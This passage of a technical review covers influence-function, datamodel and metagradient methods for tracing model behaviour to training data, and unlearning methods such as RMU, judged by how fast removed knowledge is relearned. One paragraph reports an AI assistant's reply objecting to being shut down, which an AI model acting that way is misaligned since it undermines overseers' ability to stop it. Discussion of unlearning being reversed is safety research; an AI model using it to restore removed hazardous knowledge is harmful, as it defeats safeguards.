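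Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It ignores interactions between the network's layers, so each layer has its own, much smaller table. It then approximates each layer's table with two smaller ones, one describing the numbers entering the layer and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that these inputs and gradients are statistically independent.

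A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters. Its full curvature table would have 16 trillion entries, but the two smaller tables that approximate it have 1 million and 16 million. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring the actual curvature along each of the main directions that the small tables imply, which adds 4 million numbers. Inverting the corrected approximation takes little computation, and the results apply to any number of queries (outputs whose change somebody wants to predict). Older methods needed a new calculation for each query, often with thousands of steps.

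Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. They covered only the layers that process each word separately and left out the attention layers, which move information between words.

The remaining work is computing a gradient for every training document of interest. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and the simplest approach would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, then compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. They still searched only part of the corpus, which in most experiments meant at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

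Finding the documents that shaped a given answer requires a search of the training data. A developer who wants to predict the effect of a filter already knows which documents it removes, and needs gradients only for those. If they make up 1% of the corpus, computing the gradients takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, plus the compute needed to fit EK-FAC. Every other method described here needs far more compute for a large model, although the savings depend on approximations that may be poor.

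The searches also suggest that removing a few documents seldom matters much. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the model's answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight of their queries. No sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. They conclude that many examples combined to produce the answers they studied.

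One of the queries was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. If large models also learn about hazardous subjects from text that shares few words with those subjects, a keyword filter will miss some of that text. But these results are influence estimates, and nobody tested them by retraining the model without the novel.

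### Datamodels and TRAK

Another approach, called datamodeling, measures the effects of some removals by retraining and uses the results to predict the effects of others. The researcher trains many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and records each model's output. A regression then estimates how the output depends on which examples were in the subset. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this as fitting a second model to pairs of data subsets and retrained models. To predict the effect of a filter, the researcher gives the regression the subset that the filter would leave.

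Datamodels don't require computing a Hessian or assuming that training reaches a minimum. But the usual version has one unknown for every training example, so it needs a very large number of retrained models. For a language model, a developer could divide the corpus into, say, 20 subjects and include or exclude each as a whole. A linear regression would then have 21 unknowns, including the constant, and a few dozen training runs might be enough. However, the regression couldn't predict how different filters within the same subject would affect the model, and a few dozen pretraining runs at the largest scale would cost far more than anyone would pay.

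TRAK avoids most of this retraining by using gradients. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a short list while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are. The curvature calculation then uses these short lists. If each has 4,000 numbers, the curvature table has only 16 million entries, and a computer can invert it directly.

TRAK averages the results over several saved versions of the model. With k versions, N training examples and q queries, it computes k × (N + q) gradients. Because q is usually tiny compared with N, extra queries add almost no compute. But if the examples are a pretraining corpus and k is 10, the gradients alone take about as much compute as pretraining the model ten times.

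### Differentiating through the whole training run

EK-FAC and TRAK approximate what training does, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates the actual sequence of training steps. MAGIC doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Apart from rounding errors, its derivatives are exact for one particular run with a fixed random seed.

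Every training step takes the current parameters and a batch of examples and produces new parameters. The examples' weights affect the output only through these steps, so the chain rule can recover each example's influence by working backwards:

1. Start with the finished model and compute how the output f would change with each parameter.
2. Go back one step and load the parameters and the batch from that point in training.
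3. For every example in the batch, compute how a small change in its weight would have altered that step, and therefore f.
4. Compute how f depends on the parameters as they were before the step, then repeat from step 2 until reaching the start of training.

If an example appeared in several batches, its influence is the sum of its contributions.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ itself. The parameter starts at 0, and the model trains on the number 10 and then on 4. Each step moves θ halfway towards the number, so θ is 5 after the first step and 4.5 after the second.

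We work backwards from the last step, which moved θ by −0.5, so the influence of the number 4 is −0.5. That step also halved any difference in the earlier value of θ, so only half of the first step's movement of 5 remains at the end, and the influence of 10 is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Removing 4 should raise the result by 0.5, to 5, and removing 10 should lower it by 2.5, to 2. Retraining with only that number removed gives exactly the predicted result in each case.

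Removing both numbers changes θ by −4.5, to 0, but the sum of their influences predicts a change of only −2.0. So even with exact derivatives, the estimate can be wrong when several examples are removed at once.

The backward pass needs the state of the model at every step in reverse order, and storing every state would take too much space. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only some of the states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This works only if training is exactly repeatable. REPLAY divides the run into k segments, divides each segment into k smaller ones, and so on. A run of T steps then requires about k × log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) passes through training. For 10,000 steps and k = 100, it needs about 200 states and three passes.

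One query, including the backward calculations, takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On a small image classifier, a query took 15 minutes on one A100 chip, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But each new query requires another backward pass through training, while the compute needed for the other two methods hardly changes as queries are added.

One query would cost roughly $190,000 to $310,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' model, which cost about $62,000 to train. A query's output can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so a single query can cover the average loss over all 1,273 WMDP biology questions. Running a separate query for each question would cost at least $240 million in total.

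For a single filter, training the filtered model takes less compute than using MAGIC and gives the true answer. MAGIC becomes worthwhile when a developer wants to compare more than about five filters, because one backward pass gives the influence of every example, which is enough to predict the effect of removing any set S. It could also help the developer find out which documents in a corpus matter most before designing a filter.

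### The smoothness requirement

MAGIC's derivatives are useful only if f changes smoothly with the weights, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Ordinary training often does not meet this condition. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite.

One test of smoothness trains a model three times, with no change to the training data, a small change, and twice that change. It then checks whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and shrinking its final outputs all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. If a developer makes changes like these, the predictions apply to the altered training recipe, and the original recipe may respond differently to removing the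 same data.

Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't estimate the effect of the data used in those early steps, so if hazardous text appeared there, the prediction still includes its effect.

Long runs cause further trouble. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. On the way back through training, the derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. If that rate held throughout, they would have grown by a factor of between

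1.004^30,518 ≈ 10⁵³ and 1.005^30,518 ≈ 10⁶⁶

The usual 32-bit number format holds values only up to about 3 × 10³⁸. In the actual run, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivatives kept the scores finite, but those scores had almost no relation to the results of retraining.

Lee and colleagues got much better predictions by starting from a saved model and differentiating through only 100 further steps. This method can show what the examples in those steps contributed, but not what would have happened if a subject had been missing from the beginning, which we would need to know to support a claim about pretraining filters.

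### Predicting many outputs at once

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to answer many queries about the same model. They use the fact that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so a single backward pass can measure the influence of every example on any weighted combination of queries.

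Suppose there are 500 queries and 50 backward passes, each measuring a different combination of the queries. The method approximates each query's influences with the closest mixture of the 50 results. Finding that mixture takes one additional forward pass through training for every backward pass, using a technique from Gunn's work.

The best combinations depend on the purpose. One version, MAGE, minimises the total squared error in the influences. In practice, this favours queries with the largest influences, because a quarter of the queries can account for nearly all of the total. The other, SPELL, rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, which suits a developer who wants a prediction for every test question.

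Using fewer passes makes the predictions much less accurate. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 passages from children's stories. With 50 passes for 500 queries, SPELL's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.39 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.995 for MAGIC, which used all 500 passes. At three to five training runs per pass, SPELL's 50 passes still take as much computing as 150 to 250 training runs, not counting the forward passes. That is practical for fine-tuning on 2,048 passages but not for pretraining a large model.

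Gunn's own method requires no queries in advance. It picks a small random change to the weights of all the training examples at once and, during training, tracks how every parameter would respond to that change. After repeating this for many random changes, it can estimate how removing any small set of examples would affect any output, by combining the recorded responses according to how closely each change resembles the removal.

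The method also records how the slope changes, so its predictions can follow a curve instead of a straight line. In the example with the mean, the first-order prediction for removing 10 and 4 is −1.2. Adding the second-order term gives −1.68, and adding the third gives −1.87, closer to the true change of −2.0. Gunn tested this on a tiny language model trained on people's names, by predicting how well it would handle the name "max" if the 18 names that contain an "x" had been left out of its training. These names are closely related examples of the kind a filter would remove. The higher-order predictions were more accurate than the straight-line prediction.

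The compute needed rises quickly with the accuracy required. Gunn proves that the method works if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition that the tiny model appeared to meet. The formulas in the proof call for about 60,000 directions to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error of at most a tenth of the bound on the output's sensitivity. Each direction takes more compute than an ordinary training run. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the experiment on names used only 500 directions, but even 500 pretraining runs would take far more compute than training the filtered model once.

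## Influence estimates tested against retraining

Developers can't afford to check influence estimates by retraining their largest models, but researchers can retrain small ones. They predict how a model would change without some of its data, retrain it without that data, and compare the result with the prediction. The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over many retrained models, each missing a different subset of the data.

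### The linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and Engstrom compute the score in four steps:

1. Choose what share of the training data to drop, such as 1%, and draw many random subsets that each leave out that share.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output, for instance its loss on one test question.
3. Use the influence method to predict the same outputs.
4. Rank the subsets by actual output and by predicted output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

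They repeat this for many test questions and average the results. If no two subsets tie, the correlation for n subsets is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between subset i's two ranks. Suppose that there are five subsets and the method gets the order right except for swapping the top two and the bottom two. Then Σ dᵢ² = 4, and the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the order is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are unrelated to the results.

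The score depends only on the order of the predicted changes, so a method could underestimate every change tenfold and still score 1. The score therefore can't show whether a filter would lower a WMDP result by one point or by ten.

Random variation between training runs also affects the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the actual output as an average over training runs and derives a correction for the noise that remains in practice. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reduces the noise by retraining several times on each subset with different seeds. Without such repeats, even a perfect prediction of the average gets a low score. Let s² be the variance of the average output between subsets, v² the variance between seeds, and R the number of runs per subset. The highest ordinary correlation that any prediction of the averages can be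 expected to reach is about

√(s² / (s² + v²/R))

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.95 with ten. Dropping a random 1% of the data usually changes a model very little, so s² is small and the test needs many runs per subset. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that computing the score requires retraining hundreds of models, which rules it out for large language models.

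### Accuracy on random deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing the seed. When they dropped a random 1% of the data, their method MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Earlier methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 at predicting the loss on MMLU questions, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same plots.

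The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict an average over seeds, not the output of one run. But older methods also do poorly when researchers average over seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all 1,024 passages and 50 models that each lacked a different passage. LoGRA, which approximates curvature in a similar way to EK-FAC, had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects.

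Khaddaj and colleagues, whose language-model experiments compared the effects of whole datasets, also tested TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its rank correlation was 0.21 when they applied it to the largest model and 0.19 with models up to 1,000 times smaller. Using a small model therefore lost little accuracy, but accuracy was low even with the largest model. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks (0.2² = 0.04). The researchers blame the low correlations on both the limits of current methods and the randomness of training.

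MAGIC's scores are near-perfect for small deletions but fall as the share of dropped data rises towards 20%, as expected of a straight-line approximation. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of documents, which is between those small deletions and 20%.

Both of MAGIC's tests on language models also involved fine-tuning, one with a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the other with Gemma-2B. The Gemma-2B test used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers dropped examples only from the fine-tuning data, so every retrained model kept whatever Gemma-2B had learned in pretraining. These tests didn't measure the effect of removing pretraining data, which a developer would need to know to estimate what a model would lack without its virology papers.

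### Tracing facts to documents

Researchers can also test an influence method by checking whether it finds the training examples behind a behaviour whose source they already know. Early results on language models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then used three influence methods to look for the examples responsible for the models' harmful replies.

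The influence estimation methods picked a harmful training example as the most influential in 82.5% to 95% of cases when half the examples were harmful, but in only 0.1% to 21% of cases when 8% were. RepSim, a simpler method that finds training examples with similar internal activations, picked a harmful one at least 96% of the time in both settings.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The damping that makes the Hessian invertible can outweigh the curvature information, so the estimate becomes little more than a comparison of gradients. Fine-tuning may also stop before the model converges, which makes the gradients unreliable. Finally, the size of a parameter change may be only weakly related to the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning one model on harmless data changed its parameters as much as fine-tuning it on harmful data did, but only the harmful data made it unsafe.

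The last explanation is weaker than it looks. An influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the output, so two changes of the same size can have very different predicted effects. MAGIC's later success on Gemma-2B also suggests that poor approximations were the main problem. Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and in their experiment on harmful replies they assumed which examples were influential instead of checking by removing them and retraining.

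Yu and colleagues used their invented facts to test how repetition affects tracing. In one task, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value. They varied the number of documents about each function and measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among a method's N highest-ranked ones. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 2% for any N.

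With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero even with one document per fact. BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

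Yu and colleagues found that a document's evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document obscures it. So in addition to using the negative log-odds loss, they made a second correction by scoring each document only on its highest-scoring tokens, for example the top ten.

In one setting with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The two corrections together improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all settings.

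The corrected scores are better for finding documents, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing those documents. The model was trained on the ordinary loss, so the small gradients on confidently predicted words are part of the true derivative. A developer therefore can't add up the corrected scores to predict how far a test result would fall.

Yu and colleagues also tested the corrections by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, a public set of documents and facts. They removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, changing the loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Applying both corrections increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot.

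The documents that state a fact are not always the ones a model depends on most. Jiao and colleagues compared BM25 with LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, on another version of the FTRACE data. For a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25 found 78% of the documents labelled as supporting a fact and LESS found 17%. But the model got 49% of the facts right when retrained without BM25's top ten documents, and only 37% when retrained without LESS's top ten.

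In another experiment, the researchers planted false facts in the fine-tuning data, such as "Google" where the right answer was "Microsoft". They tested the models on questions that had always produced the false answer, so the rate of false answers started at 100%. They then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each planted answer, and retrained. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to 1% with gradient similarity, 23% with LESS, 27% with BM25 and 33% with Grad-Dot. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS did best, at 12%.

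They didn't remove random examples for comparison, so retraining alone may have caused some of each fall. The differences between methods are more informative, and show that no method was best for every model.

Jiao and colleagues also mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and used several methods to select 30 examples to remove. Removing those selected with LESS produced the safest retrained model in all nine combinations of model and test. But the 8-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe replies 72% of the time on one test, probably because the remaining unsafe examples were enough to teach the behaviour.

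### Ten documents with the same fact

Influence functions work especially poorly for information that appears more than once. Suppose ten documents state a fact, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. The model's accuracy on the fact is 1 if at least one of the documents remains in the training data, and 0 otherwise.

| Documents removed | Sum of the individual effects | Actual change in accuracy |
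|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a fact appears in only ten training documents, and the model would still learn it from any nine of them. Removing any one document has no effect, so adding up the individual effects predicts that removing all ten would also have no effect. But the model would lose the fact completely if all ten were removed.

A test on random deletions would almost never reveal this error. If each document has a 1% chance of removal, the chance that all ten go is

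0.01^10 = 10⁻²⁰

If a fact appears in ten training documents and a random 20% of the data is dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. In a test with a few hundred random subsets, at least one of the documents would almost certainly remain in every subset. A method that gave the ten documents no influence would therefore be right in every test, even though it would be wrong about the effect of a filter that removed all ten.

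The same problem applies to a subject with millions of documents. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the corpus, including, by the earlier estimate, about 4 million hazardous documents. Dropping 8.4% of the corpus at random would remove about 8.4% of those hazardous documents. Between one random subset and another, that share would have a standard deviation of only

√(0.084 × 0.916 / 4,000,000) ≈ 0.00014

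or 0.014 percentage points. All the random subsets would contain practically the same amount of hazardous text, so they can't test how a model responds when nearly all of it is gone. An LDS of 0.97 on these subsets would mean that the method correctly ranks the small differences between them, not that it can predict the effect of removing the subject.

Repetition makes influence functions underestimate the effect of removing a group, but they can also overestimate it. If a model needs two documents to answer a question, removing either one lowers its accuracy from 1 to 0. Adding the two effects predicts a fall of 2, twice the true one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports tests on coherent groups, such as examples from one source or with a shared feature, in much simpler models than today's. Influence functions tended to underestimate the effect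 in every setting except for groups with negative influence on the test loss. They are likely to underestimate the effect of removing facts that appear in many papers and textbooks too.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example that involves both kinds of error. Four groups of training data form two pairs, and a model succeeds only if it has at least one group from each pair. Of the six ways to keep two groups, four lead to success and two to failure. The groups play identical roles, so a fair division of credit gives each a score of 1/4. Any two scores then add up to 1/2, so the sum is the same whether the model succeeds or fails.

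A training set might contain two sources for each step of a hazardous procedure. Removing both sources for one step would stop the model from learning the procedure, but removing one source for each step would not. Influence scores for individual sources predict the same result in both cases.

### Predicting the effect of a whole set

A method can allow for repetition by scoring a set of documents together. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, start from a formula of the form

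predicted usefulness of a set = Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the relevance of document i to the test, uᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, and λ sets the size of the penalty for overlap. The squared length of the summed directions is ‖2u‖² = 4‖u‖² for two identical documents, but 2‖u‖² for two equally strong documents that push in unrelated directions. The duplicates therefore have a larger penalty and add less to the prediction. GRASP replaces the full directions with short numerical summaries to save computation. Min and colleagues tuned the penalties on separate development tasks.

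GRASP's tests, unlike MAGIC's, covered pretraining. They used 50-million-parameter models trained on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. GRASP's average rank correlation over five sets of test questions was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training, and 0.118 for TRAK. Without the terms for overlap, GRASP's correlation was 0.086.

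Accounting for overlap mattered most when the researchers removed a lot of text. The table gives the correlations on SciQ, a test of science questions.

| Share of text removed | GRASP without overlap terms | Full GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 20% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 10% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 5% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 1% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

When only 1% of the text was missing, the overlap terms made no difference. Most of the documents that repeated the missing information were still in the training data, as in the example with ten documents.

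GRASP improves on adding up scores, but a correlation of about 0.5 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Min and colleagues didn't test removing a whole subject, and they caution that the results may not carry over to much larger models. The formula also can't represent the ten-document case exactly. For k identical documents, its prediction has the form ak − bk², which can't rise from 0 to 1 with the first document and then stay at 1 for the next nine.

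### Influence scores as a way to choose experiments

Even an inaccurate method of estimating influence can suggest which documents are worth removing. The developer then retrains without those documents and measures the effect, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the influence estimate. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) recommend using influence scores this way in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*.

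Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the web pages that made a 160-million-parameter model produce toxic text. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also lowered the model's score on the LAMBADA reading test by 13%.

After retraining showed that the obvious way of using influence scores did not work, Coalson and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens. Common words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text had inflated the scores of some documents. The researchers corrected for this and used the scores to discourage the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, which made toxic output 4 to 10 times rarer in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

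Toxic language appears in many kinds of text, so this may be a harder case than a technical fact found in a few papers. But a developer who uses influence scores to look for hazardous documents still has to check the documents they identify. When Jiao and colleagues added examples of safe refusals to the training data, the LESS method often misidentified them as unsafe because the style was similar. A search for hazardous virology could likewise flag laboratory safety guidance as dangerous protocols.

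The results of retraining are also easier to interpret when removal has an effect. If a capability falls much further than it does after removing the same number of similar documents at random, the chosen documents mattered, however the developer found them. If the capability remains, the method may have picked the wrong documents, or the model may have learned the same thing from others. In the ten-document case, a keyword search might find all ten documents, but exact influence scores wouldn't help the developer find any of them, because all ten scores are zero.

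A developer could therefore use influence scores to look for hazardous documents that a keyword list missed, search for similar ones, and remove the whole group in a retraining experiment, usually on a smaller model.

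## Unlearning as a substitute for never having trained on the data

Unlearning produces a model that can be tested, whereas influence methods only predict how particular outputs would change. A developer trains the finished model a little further to remove its knowledge of a subject, then tests what it can no longer do. This usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so the developer can edit the largest model itself and remove several subjects in turn. If the edited model behaved like one trained without the data, testing it would show what that counterfactual model could do.

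Much of the early work on unlearning aimed instead to remove one person's data from a trained model, to comply with laws such as the EU's right to be forgotten. The *forget set* is the data to be removed, and the *retain set* is the data on which the model's performance should stay the same.

### The formal standard

The usual standard is the match between distributions of models that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which requires edited models to be statistically indistinguishable from models retrained without the forget set. To remove a whole subject, the comparison has to be with models retrained without any text on it. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, write the standard as two inequalities, which must hold for every set R of possible parameter values:

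P(edited model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in R) + δ

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(edited model in R) + δ

R could be, for instance, all the parameter values with which a model passes a certain test. The value ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference, which matters most for outcomes that almost never occur in retrained models.

Suppose that 1% of retrained models could explain a certain dangerous step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of edited models that could explain it is at most

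e^0.1 × 0.01 + 0.001 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. With ε = 3 the limit is about 20%, which is too loose to be of much use. When both parameters are zero, the two distributions are identical.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee survives any further processing of the model, which includes fine-tuning. An edited model that met the standard with small ε and δ would therefore relearn the subject about as slowly as a retrained model. Much faster relearning shows that the edit does not meet that standard.

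Nobody can directly check whether a large network that has unlearned data matches one retrained without it, because that would mean comparing distributions over billions of parameters. Methods with proven guarantees exist for simple models, but Georgiev and colleagues report that those for neural networks tend to reduce accuracy or require major changes to training. Researchers therefore compare the models' outputs. Georgiev and colleagues produced 100 image classifiers by unlearning and 100 by retraining, then compared the two groups' distributions of confidence in the right answer for each image. An older test checks only whether a model treats forgotten examples like examples it never trained on, so a model that answers at random would pass.

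An unlearned model can match a retrained one on the tested inputs but differ from it on similar inputs. Hsu and colleagues altered images from the forget set too slightly to notice. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10, the unlearned model recognised the altered versions better than the retrained model did.

### What the editing methods change

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. On its own this soon ruins the model, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. The quantity to minimise is then

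−(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where α sets how strongly to protect other knowledge. The method acts on the model's outputs and can change any parameter.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on the model's internal activity instead. Write h(x) for the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer computes from text x, and h₀(x) for the same numbers in the original model. In the form given in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), RMU minimises

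‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and β is the weight on preserving everything else. When the model reads hazardous text, its later layers receive a nearly meaningless signal. RMU usually changes only a few layers.

*Circuit breaking*, also from 2024, trains small added matrices to make activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original model's, while keeping activations on harmless text the same. It penalizes the cosine similarity between the old and new activations on harmful text until that similarity reaches zero, so it needs no random target. The original weights do not change.

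These objectives specify what to disrupt and what to protect, but not how much a model retrained without the data would still know. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. When they ran SCRUB, a popular method that includes gradient ascent, on CIFAR-10, individual images reached the level of the retrained models at different times. Many then went past it, so no single stopping point was right for all of them.

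### How fast the knowledge comes back

If an edit only blocks access to knowledge, a little fine-tuning may restore it. Researchers therefore fine-tune the edited model on the removed subject, measure how much text it needs to return to the original loss, and do the same with a model trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models, fine-tuning on equal parts biology and other text. The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion).

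| Model | Biology tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then edited with RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Trained with the narrow filter | 85 million | 62% |
| Trained with the broad filter | 92 million | 67% |

The filtered models needed well over half as much biology data as the unfiltered model had seen in pretraining, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The edited model needed less than a tenth of what the unfiltered model had seen.

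Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap with medical text. Their 1.8-billion-parameter document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Larger models of every type needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, but that share fell fastest for RMU.

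Token counts from different studies are not comparable. Each fine-tuning step in the Wikipedia test used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed to catch up on medical papers. The learning rate also matters, and Rathi and Radford picked the fastest one for each model. This is fairer than using the same rate for all, because edited and filtered models may respond best to different rates.

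An edited model that relearns several times faster than a filtered one must have kept something from its original training, but it is less clear what. The facts may still be in the weights but no longer affect the output. Or the model may have lost the facts but kept related knowledge, such as familiarity with technical terms, that helps it relearn them quickly. The same question comes up in *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. The paper counts the training steps a model needs to relearn the language, then swaps layers between models to find which layers make relearning faster.

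Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even a nearly perfect edit of a model's outputs can leave this advantage in place. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the same outputs.

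All three models now gave nearly the same answers. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The result was similar for models that were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since the outputs matched, the difference must have come from the weights. A developer who tests only the outputs of an edited model could correctly predict every answer the counterfactual model would give and still be wrong about how easily somebody could restore the ability.

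### Recovering facts that the fine-tuning never mentions

Relearning speed alone can't show whether a model still had the facts or only had background knowledge that made them easier to learn, because the fine-tuning data may teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by unlearning a set of independent facts, fine-tuning the model on four fifths of them, and testing it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one organisation was founded doesn't reveal when another was, so a model that answers the remaining questions correctly must still have had the answers in its weights.

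They applied gradient ascent, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, keeping the loss of accuracy on other subjects within 5%. The facts included dates of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. To measure what came back, they used

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

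For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate after fine-tuning was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered much of the lost knowledge.

The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. Above chance, the edited model has recovered

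(52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25) ≈ 79%

of the original's knowledge, which is still most of it.

As a control, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays, took a model that had never trained on them, and fine-tuned it on four fifths of the list. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, which is not far above guessing and supports the method. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so experiments that teach a model facts this way and then unlearn them can overstate how well unlearning works on pretraining data.

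A low score on this test wouldn't prove that the facts are gone. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some might not help recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills. For example, there is no obvious way to split programming into parts so that learning some doesn't help with the rest.

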